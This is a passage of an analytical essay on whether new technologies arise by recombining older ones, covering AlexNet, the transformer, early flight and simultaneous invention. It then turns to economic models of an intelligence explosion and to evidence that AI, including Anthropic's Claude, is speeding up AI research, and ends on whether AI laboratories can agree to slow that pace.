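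In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to computing power, which grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. But their comparison over time uses only two models, Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, and ends before most of the gains from reinforcement learning.

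Among smaller models from major developers, by contrast, the computing power needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. Within the same company, models at the 90th percentile used computing power 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Across all 809 models, computing power explained only 32 per cent of the differences in performance.

### What recombination explains

Recombination explains what these systems are made of and why they couldn't have appeared much earlier. It explains the transformer's timing particularly well, because every borrowed part in the table had entered deep learning within the previous three years. AlexNet took longer, appearing 23 years after LeCun's group combined convolution with backpropagation. The people who kept working on neural networks during those years preserved the skills that others needed once the data and chips became available.

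Recombination doesn't explain how large the gains became. The transformer's advantage over recurrent networks would have stayed modest if nobody had paid for much larger training runs. In 2012, testing a good combination of older parts took little money, and AlexNet's team could train on two gaming graphics cards that cost a few hundred dollars each. Competing with the leading AI developers now takes billions of dollars, and the availability of parts can't explain why investors were willing to provide that money.

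Scale largely explains the best models' progress between 2022 and early 2025. But scale alone doesn't adequately explain progress over the whole period since 2012, because the same spending on recurrent networks would probably have produced far less improvement.

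## Whether the account explains invention or only redescribes it

Anyone can list the parts of AlexNet or the transformer now that both have succeeded, but any object can be broken down this way. A stone hand axe combines a kind of rock, a hammerstone and a way of striking. If a device seemed to contain no earlier technology, a defender of the combinatorial account could keep dividing it until something familiar turned up. If no evidence could count against the claim that new things combine old ones, the claim describes inventions without explaining them.

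Dan Gordon makes a similar criticism in his review for Issues in Science and Technology. Darwin's theory contradicted what many people believed about species, but Gordon asks whether anyone had seriously doubted that technologies come from other technologies. He also asks what Arthur's theory allows us to predict.

Arthur says that radically new devices arrive in jumps, whereas Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, attribute human technology to gradual, cumulative change. They disagree about how parts come together, but both sides accept that new technologies build on old ones.

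Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, are more sympathetic. They accept that combination explains the long-run history of technology, but warn that the account risks becoming a "post hoc description of outcomes" unless someone explains how people choose what to combine.

### What counts as a part

Arthur lists the parts of the Global Positioning System (GPS) as satellites, computer chips, radio receivers, transmitters and atomic clocks. A receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive. But the satellites' clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, because of effects that Einstein's theories of relativity describe. Radio waves travel at 300,000 kilometres a second, so each day's error corresponds to a distance of

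300,000 × 0.000038 ≈ 11 kilometres

GPS engineers use the theory of relativity to correct for differences between the rates of clocks on satellites and clocks on the ground. If the theory counts as a component of GPS, then any useful idea can be a component, and the account that new technologies are built from existing ones would fit any invention. If it doesn't count, the list of components omits something the engineers needed.

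People also discover parts by finding uses for them. Felin and Singell give the example of hunters who dug pits to trap large animals, which turned the ground into part of a technology. Nobody listing the hunters' available components beforehand would have included the ground. Unlike the alphabet, technology has no fixed list of elements.

Modules don't solve this problem by themselves. It would be circular to define a module as something people can recombine and then explain recombination by the existence of modules. In *Modularity and recombination in technological evolution*, the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau (2016) looks instead at how people make things. His example is a change in how early humans struck flakes from stone. He argues that recombination depends on inventing an interface between a module and the longer procedure it goes into. On this view, making the parts fit is itself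 an invention that a list of parts leaves out.

### Why this combination, and why then

The maser, a forerunner of the laser that amplifies microwaves, shows how easily the account can fit any date of invention. The physicist Charles Townes had the idea in 1951. Brian Potter, in a passage quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, cites a historian's view that the technology and science behind it had existed for decades. Einstein, for example, had described the underlying effect in 1917. The maser therefore looks like a combination that was possible long before anyone thought of it.

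But Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the same idea independently in Moscow at about the same time. A defender can reply that something must have been missing until then, probably the microwave equipment and skills that came out of wartime radar. That may well be right, but a defender can almost always find a missing part after a long delay, and can say after a short one that the parts had just become available.

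The account also does little to explain why most combinations fail. In Koppl and colleagues' equation, the chance of success depends on how many things people combine, but not on which ones. Felin and Singell point out that a locomotive, an ink pot and a mustard seed therefore have the same chance as a glider, an engine and a propeller.

Newly discovered effects are another difficulty for the account, which Arthur has answered in two ways. In his August 2009 essay, he counted radar as another case of combination, because engineers built it from existing radio equipment. A month later, he called combining building blocks and capturing new phenomena two separate "legs" of his theory. The second answer is better because it allows for novelty that doesn't come from combining parts.

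Gordon also complains that Arthur leaves out economic interests and politics. He expects anti-ageing creams to develop faster than cheap mosquito nets, and a shortage of parts can't explain the difference. The best defence of Arthur's account narrows it to the claim that parts limit what people can make, and accepts that money, law and interest help decide which of those things they do make.

### What the account rules out

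The account rules out a working device before its parts exist, although someone can have the idea earlier. Reginald Fessenden patented the heterodyne principle in 1902, but it worked poorly in radio receivers until engineers had the triode oscillator. The rule is close to a truism, but it becomes useful when someone names the missing part in advance. An engineer in 1902 could have correctly said that heterodyne reception needed a better oscillator.

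A more interesting prediction is that complex devices need simpler ones before them. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator with at least 30 bronze gears, is more than 2,000 years old, and no earlier geared device of similar complexity survives. Historians assume that simpler ones existed, partly because Cicero describes an earlier machine by Archimedes. They are probably right, but ancient bronze was often melted down, so failing to find predecessors could never refute the prediction. Computer experiments can test it better. Gordon thinks that simulations like Arthur and Polak's prove little, but when Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the list of needs, longer adders did not appear, although they still could have.

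The intermediate steps don't have to be useful in themselves if someone is willing to pay for them. The builders of the first atomic bombs developed porous barriers and pump seals that had no other customer at the time. People can plan several steps ahead, so they depend less on useful intermediates than Arthur and Polak's program does.

If new technologies are built from existing ones, inventions should also cluster after an enabling component appears, as they did after the triode. Around 1912 and 1913, de Forest, Edwin Armstrong, Irving Langmuir and Alexander Meissner each found that feeding a triode's output back to its input gave much stronger amplification. But telephone companies badly wanted an amplifier for long-distance lines in those years, so a theory based on demand would also have predicted a cluster.

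### When several inventors reach the same device

If an invention becomes possible when its last part appears, several people should reach it at about the same time. Aronson says Arthur's view helps explain why this happens so often. Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office, according to another passage from Potter in (Roughly) Daily (2025). Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison.

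Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 cases is weaker evidence about devices than its length suggests. Most entries are discoveries in mathematics and science, and only the last 13 form a group of mechanical inventions, such as the typewriter and the steamboat. Whether two people invented the same thing also depends on how broadly one describes it. Both the Wright brothers and Samuel Langley are listed as inventors of the flying machine, although Langley's machines flew only as unpiloted models.

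Chance can also produce many shared discoveries. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 people who each reach, without looking, for one of 1,000 apples. In 1963 he compared the expected result with 264 shared discoveries that the sociologist Robert Merton had studied:

| People per discovery | Merton's cases | Expected in 1,000 apples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 368 |
| One | Unknown | 368 |
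| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |
| Five or more | 17 | About 4 |

The match is close for two, three and four people, even though no particular discovery is inevitable in this model and more than a third of the apples stay on the tree. The excess in the last row suggests that some discoveries attract far more people than others.

The economist Matt Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that shared discovery is possible. To find out how common it is, researchers have to start from all discoveries in a field. In structural biology, where scientists register nearly every protein structure, about 2.9 per cent of structures involved more than one team. A 1966 survey of academics suggests roughly 2.5 per cent per project. Among US patent applications, only about 0.02 per cent led to formal disputes over who invented something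 first. The patent figure is probably too low, since an inventor who hears of a rival may never apply.

Clancy uses these rates to ask what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If others have a 3 per cent chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

For an important discovery, the yearly chance might be 10 per cent, which lowers the result to 12 per cent. Important problems attract more people. Protein structures that several teams worked out averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. So the famous cases on Ogburn and Thomas's list are probably much more typical of major inventions than of minor ones.

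In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. The combinatorial account covers only the first of these conditions. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton also argued that a discovery made by one person would usually have been made later by somebody else. This claim is as hard to refute as the claim that everything is a combination, because discoveries made by one person and discoveries made by several both count as support for it.

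Kelly says that proving an invention inevitable would require running history again. The Cold War came close to doing this for mathematics. Clancy describes how Soviet and American mathematicians started from much the same body of work but developed different subfields. He quotes a 1990 newspaper article in which the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had recently asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. The same existing ideas can therefore lead to quite different new ones.

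### Rival explanations of the aeroplane

Gliders had carried people since the 1850s, but steam engines were too heavy for powered flight. By 1903 Wilbur and Orville Wright could combine a glider with a petrol engine, propellers and bicycle chains. Other theories of invention emphasize different parts of the story:

| Approach | What it explains best | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Combination (Arthur) | Why powered flight had to wait for a light engine | Why others with similar parts failed |
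| Variation and selection (George Basalla, John Ziman) | How the Wrights improved their gliders | Why they added an engine when they did |
| Knowledge (Mokyr) | Why careful measurement paid off | Why these two people did it |
| Social construction (Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker) | Why builders disagreed about what a good aeroplane was | Why some wings lift better than others |
| A space of designs (Andreas Wagner and William Rosen) | Why different builders reached similar designs | Who would get there first |

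Basalla argued in 1988 that every new artefact descends from an earlier one. *The Cultural Evolution of Technology and Science* (Mesoudi, Laland and colleagues, 2015) similarly explains technological change by variation, selection and transmission between people. The Wrights' work fits this description better than Arthur's contrast with Darwin suggests. They built gliders in 1900, 1901 and 1902, tested about 200 wing surfaces in a wind tunnel and kept the features that worked. Ziman, who edited a book on technological evolution, accepted that such variation is partly deliberate. Gradual change and combination can also occur together. In the simulation in *Is the cultural evolution of technology cumulative or combinatorial?* (Winters, 2020), agents both modify and combine technologies.

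Mokyr's approach draws attention to what the Wrights learned. They calculated lift from the formula

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

where k is a constant for air pressure. The usual value of k was 0.005, and the Wrights found that it should be about 0.0033, so a wing produced a third less lift than the usual value implied. Felin and Singell blame the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal's coefficients, but the Wrights' later tests showed that these were roughly right for his own wing, and k was a large part of the error. The Wrights also realized that a propeller is a rotating wing, and used their wing data to design one.

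Pinch and Bijker studied how different groups can want different things from the same device. When the air-filled bicycle tyre appeared in 1888, its makers offered a smoother ride, but racing cyclists accepted it only after riders using it began winning races. Similarly, many aeroplane builders wanted a machine that balanced itself, while the Wrights, who made bicycles, expected the pilot to keep balancing it. This helps explain why the Wrights worked so hard on steering.

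Wagner and Rosen argued in 2014 that biological and technological innovation have much in common, including trial and error and repeated independent origins. They proposed treating both as searches through a space of possible designs. Their proposal revives a comparison with biology that Arthur had largely set aside. For the aeroplane, though, the proposal mostly restates the problem, because someone still has to determine which designs were close to one another.

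Langley's failure helps separate these explanations. He had wings, propellers, a much more powerful petrol engine than the Wrights had, and $50,000 from the US War Department. His full-size machine crashed twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The list of parts can't explain why they succeeded and he failed. The Wrights knew more about wings and control, which can explain much of the difference, although Langley's machine was also structurally weak.

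Felin and Singell say that people find good combinations by forming theories and testing them. But Langley also had a theory. He had concluded from experiments that flying faster takes less power, which is true only over a limited range of speeds. Marconi believed that radio waves could cross the Atlantic when most physicists said they travelled in straight lines, and he was right, for reasons scientists understood only later. If we can tell which theories were good only by seeing who succeeded, this explanation also depends on hindsight.

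### Forecasting new combinations

To make the account a stronger theory, someone would have to fix the list of components in advance and then forecast which combinations will succeed. Patent codes provide such a list, though an imperfect one. *Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* (2024) sets out a simple forecast of how many patents will have both code A and code B:

expected patents = N(A) × N(B) × e^(c₁S + c₀)

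N(A) and N(B) are the numbers of patents with codes A and B, S measures how similar the contexts of the two codes are, and c₁ and c₀ are constants fitted to past patents. Doubling the number of patents with code A doubles the forecast.

Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, tried to forecast pairs of technologies that nobody had patented together before. They trained a language model on patent texts and treated about 7,200 technology codes as extra words. They rank a pair as likely to combine if the model gives its two codes similar vectors, which happens when inventors describe the technologies in similar ways.

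The test of the ranking used patents from 2024 and counted a new pair as a real innovation only if it occurred much more often than chance would suggest. The method gave a real innovation a higher score than a randomly chosen other pair about 94 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and a much larger language model used in a simpler way achieved about 86 per cent. Pairs that first combined in 2023 had already stood out, on average, in 2006.

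A score of 94 per cent sounds more useful than it is, because only one pair in 20,000 counted as a real innovation. Suppose there are 20 million untried pairs, of which 1,000 will succeed. If a forecaster picks the top 1 per cent, or 200,000 pairs, and catches half of the successes, then

500 / 200,000 = 1 in 400

of the picks are right. That is 50 times better than choosing at random, and could help a research agency decide where to look, but it doesn't identify the next invention.

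The method also can't detect combinations within a single code, and it considers only two codes at a time. *Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs* (2025) describes a way to forecast larger sets. It is unclear how far good forecasts support Arthur's account, because the similar language may show that related technologies are easier to combine, or that inventors have already started working on the same problems.

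A new pair on a patent isn't necessarily a success either. In *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026) grouped 201,710 new pairs by how often later inventors reused them, then tried to predict each pair's group from seven facts known in its first year. Their predictions scored 0.914 on the same scale, where guessing scores 0.5. But the year a pair appeared was enough to score 0.874, so the other facts added only 0.04. A further test suggested that the year was predictive mainly because the kinds of technology people patented had changed over time.

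Drugs may offer a better test than patent codes. Chemists can identify a molecule's functional groups without relying on patent examiners, and clinical trials produce failures as well as successes. A researcher could publish a ranking of untested combinations of these groups, wait for the trials, and check whether it predicted the results better than a ranking based only on how common each group already was.

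## Whether AI capability builds itself

The statement that AI "builds itself" can mean three things: each model gives developers more to build the next one with, progress speeds up as models improve, or nobody can choose to slow that progress any more.

### More to build with

Developers now have more to build with. They fine-tune and merge existing models, and they use older models to filter training text and grade newer models' answers.

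Unlike most components, an AI model can be part of a product and also write code for its own successor. The triode became part of radios and computers, but it didn't help engineers design them. A technology can help to build itself for decades without improving any faster. Engineers have long designed new computer chips with software that runs on older ones, yet transistor counts kept doubling at about the same pace, and each doubling eventually took 18 times as many researchers as it once had.

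### Feedback and diminishing returns

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones re-examined his argument in 2019 with a simple model. Let S be the capability of an AI system that does all the work of improving itself. In suitable units,

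dS/dt = S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. β is positive if improvements get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, and negative in the opposite case. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β), which falls as S rises whenever β is positive. If S starts at 1:

| β | Capability after 1 year | Capability after 10 years | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
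| 1 | 2 | 11 | Fades |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 | Fades |
| 0 | 2.7 | About 22,000 | Constant |
| −0.5 | 4 | Already infinite, after 2 years | Rises without limit |

With β at 0.5, the AI keeps improving itself for ever and gains more capability each year than the year before. But its growth rate falls from 100 per cent a year at the start to 17 per cent after ten years. Capability explodes only in the last row of the table, although every row includes feedback.

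### The condition for an explosion

Real AI progress depends on chips and money as well as on software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled an economy in which AI takes over work in several sectors and progress in each sector helps the others. Growth becomes explosive if

f(Y) + f(S)/β(S) + f(H)/β(H) + f(A)/((1 − α)β(A)) > 1

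- f is the share of tasks that AI has taken over from people: f(Y) in producing goods and services, f(S) in software research, f(H) in research on computer hardware and f(A) in research on all other technology.
- β is the strength of diminishing returns in each kind of research, before counting any help from AI. Once a technology has doubled, the next doubling needs 2^β times as much research effort to arrive as quickly.
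- α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings.

The first term has no β because it describes production rather than research. AI workers raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more AI workers. The last term includes 1 − α because better technology in general also increases investment in ordinary machines and buildings, which raise output again.

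For hardware, Davidson and colleagues use a β of 0.2, so each doubling makes the next one about 15 per cent harder (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). That fits Bloom and colleagues' history of the transistor, since 21 such doublings multiply the effort by about 18. Now suppose AI does 20 per cent of hardware research. When chips become twice as good, the same money buys twice as much AI work, and total research effort rises by a factor of 2^0.2, which is again about 15 per cent. The extra effort exactly covers the extra difficulty:

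f(H)/β(H) = 0.2/0.2 = 1

Software research has a β of 1, so each doubling makes the next one twice as hard. Doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, but total research effort doubles only if AI does all of the research. Complete automation brings the sum to 1/1 = 1, exactly the threshold. Progress would then continue at a steady rate, and a little automation elsewhere would make it explosive. If β were 1.25, automating all software research would bring the sum to only 0.8, below the threshold.

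In a summary for non-specialists, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, put the threshold at 13 per cent if AI automates the same share of tasks everywhere. Automating 8 per cent would already double long-run growth. (One of the four, Anton Korinek, has since joined the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research before he went there.)

They also ran a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in every other sector, so the first three terms alone come to

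0.05 + 1/1 + 0.05/0.2 = 1.3

In the model, the economy reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that the equations give infinite output. Real output cannot be infinite, so the model stops being usable at that point.

The six years in the simulation depend on a generous assumption that more work on the tasks AI can do always makes up for a shortage of work on the tasks only people can do. Without that assumption, the human tasks can become bottlenecks, which Davidson and colleagues call an important feature of the economics of AI. They show that an explosion is still possible with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that an economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to explode.

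### Weak links

An endless supply of code is worth little to a team that can't decide what to test. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built their model around such weak links, the tasks that output can't do without. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I*, they first calculate what would happen if machines did some of the economy's tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

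(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of spending that went to those tasks beforehand. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the US economy, and Jones and Tonetti put work that people could do remotely on a computer at about a third. The formula gives:

| σ | Gain from infinitely good software | Gain from infinitely good computer work |
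|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 240% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, whereas Davidson and colleagues assume a σ of 1 in calculating their figures of 13 per cent and six years. Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from this difference.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation produce ideas, which lead to more automation. They ran the model twice, once with machines improving at the rate they have across American private business, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

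| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement, compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 9.6% a year by 2040 |
| Explosion | None for at least 75 years | About 2060 |
| Strength of feedback (above 1 is explosive) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the slower case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had never accelerated. In the faster case, incomes explode only when machines can do every essential task. If people must always do 3 per cent of the tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year.

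The last row of the table shows how close the two papers are on feedback. Jones and Tonetti's slower case falls just short of their own threshold for an explosion, so weak links matter there mostly because they slow the acceleration.

Jones and Tonetti's weakest input is their history of automation. They asked ChatGPT to list about a hundred tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in past years. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The results have also changed between drafts. The figures above are from a preliminary version dated March 2026, but in July the blog Bayesian Investor (2026) quoted 13 per cent growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent.

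Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model contains nothing specific to AI. It puts all ideas into a single stock, so an idea for a better AI system counts the same as an idea for a better tractor, and AI can't improve itself separately from the rest of the economy. Researchers in the model also can't concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back, although that is where the profits would be. Rosenberg's lathe makers did concentrate on such problems when better cutting steel exposed the weak parts of their machines. Both objections suggest that the model's dates are too late, but Coey offers no alternative model to show by how much.

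Both papers are about economic output, which isn't the same as AI capability. AI could improve explosively inside a few companies while hospitals and building sites changed slowly. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may speed up the risks while delaying the benefits, because damaging one link can break a whole chain. Someone with a very capable AI could attack the financial system long before AI had transformed the economy.

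### What AI does in AI research

AI companies are the best place to look for a faster loop, and they are also the main source of evidence about it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed figures on how the company uses its Claude models:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | A few per cent, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
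| Code added per engineer per day | The 2024 level | 8 times as much, spring 2026 |
| Speed-up of a small AI training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 |
| Claude's next step judged better than a researcher's wrong turn | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

In the third row, Claude had to make a program run faster without changing its results. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the program was at the start, so the 52-fold speedup doesn't carry over to real training runs.

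The last row comes from 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. So Claude can catch some mistakes, but it is still a poor substitute for a researcher who is on the right track.

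Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of how well a weak model can train a stronger one. The score was 0 per cent if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 100 per cent if it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

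An AI can sometimes supply the central idea as well. The 3-SAT problem asks whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and most computer scientists believed that the time any method needs must also grow exponentially. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October 2026 without human input. The algorithm refuted this hypothesis, on which many other results depended. The result is strong evidence that AI can invent, but a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't in itself make the next Claude more capable.

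### How much faster

Such figures are hard to turn into a single measure of speed. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, showed that the same rise could mean either that writing code became at least 23 times as fast but extra code adds little, or that it sped up much less but each extra piece is worth a lot.

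People's own estimates also differ. In Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said AI let them produce four times as much, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. In a wider survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that a combined benchmark score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the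 acceleration to AI.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The estimate also applies mostly to tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The 80 per cent is particularly uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to buy more of it. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

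software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI makes research labour four times as productive and computing power stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast, which would account for all of METR's estimate. But doubling labour and computing power together also makes progress twice as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50 per cent. Even if he is right, AI could still be the reason Anthropic bought the extra computing power, though the company also had to find the money and the chips.

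Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Claude was then writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. A new method can therefore produce a speedup about as large as the one METR measured.

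A single jump in the pace of research can't show whether an explosion is under way. If AI has doubled that pace but doesn't increase it further, capability will grow faster than before, but at a steady rate. In an explosion, each gain in capability speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next gain. To detect this, METR would have to find the pace rising repeatedly. Its researchers saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the sign of β.

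Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for this, "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In a document published in August 2026, the company said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's likely range is so wide that nobody can say exactly when the threshold is crossed.

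### When checking becomes the slowest step

As AI speeds up some parts of research, the remaining parts take up a larger share of the time. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and half deciding what to write and checking it. If writing the code took no time, output would only double. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, because its engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck.

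For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. As in Weitzman's model, extra ideas add little once testing limits progress, though better ideas would still help. The survey came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, and it measured scientists' perceptions rather than their output.

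Software figures support the same conclusion. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't increase as much as coding activity either. We can't tell from these totals which step limited the others. Reviewing and testing are likely causes, but programmers may also have written the extra code for projects that nobody needed.

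AI can do some of the checking. Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. In mathematics, a computer can verify a complete formal proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. OpenAI, whose AI also refuted the hypothesis about 3-SAT, released a proof of this kind.

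New AI methods are harder to check than proofs because small tests can be misleading. The transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grew with scale, so a small test would have understated it. The Claude agents' method looked better in small tests than on full-sized models. Even if an AI comes up with a method quickly, a developer who wants to be sure it works may have to train a large model, which takes weeks or months and a lot of money.

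Work without a clear right answer is also hard to check. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own daily work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, according to its *Our latest work*. Someone still has to correct the results, and that person's time limits how much of the work an organization can hand over to AI.

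Anthropic answers this kind of objection by arguing that AI research seldom depends on flashes of insight. Ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if people keep setting the direction, each can then steer far more work. This is a good argument for expecting faster progress, but a person who steers ten times as many projects also has ten times as many results to judge. Whether progress keeps accelerating therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the judging too.

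### Whether anyone can choose the pace

Arthur's comparison with a coral reef leaves out the organisms that build the reef. In AI, their counterparts include companies that compete for customers and governments that compete for power. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing to automate AI research. Brinsa notes that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Anthropic itself was then improving its models about twice as fast as before.

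Anthropic explains this by saying that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who is in front. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. Invented payoffs show what has to be true for this to work. Each cell gives the value to A and then to B:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

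A does best to match what it expects B to do, whether that is slowing down or racing. Both can therefore end up racing although both would prefer to slow down, and reliable inspections could be enough to get them to stop. But if racing ahead of a cautious rival were worth 5 instead of 3, A would race whatever B did, and an agreement would also need penalties. A company or government has a reason to claim the first set of payoffs even if it has the second.

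Inspections would be difficult. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that it took decades to build the trust and inspection systems behind arms control treaties. An agreement would have to cover several countries, whose governments may fear each other more than they fear AI. But a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, even if it's easier to hide what its chips are computing.

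Companies sometimes hold back a release despite competition. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). But GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after the news, and shelving a release doesn't stop the research behind it. The decision changed which model people got and when, and may have changed the overall pace of AI development very little.

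OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, proposing that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. More capable models tend to have lower perplexity.

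Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text. The fact that two competitors are discussing how to restrain themselves is evidence that people still have a choice, but the companies have not yet agreed on a limit or on how to measure it.

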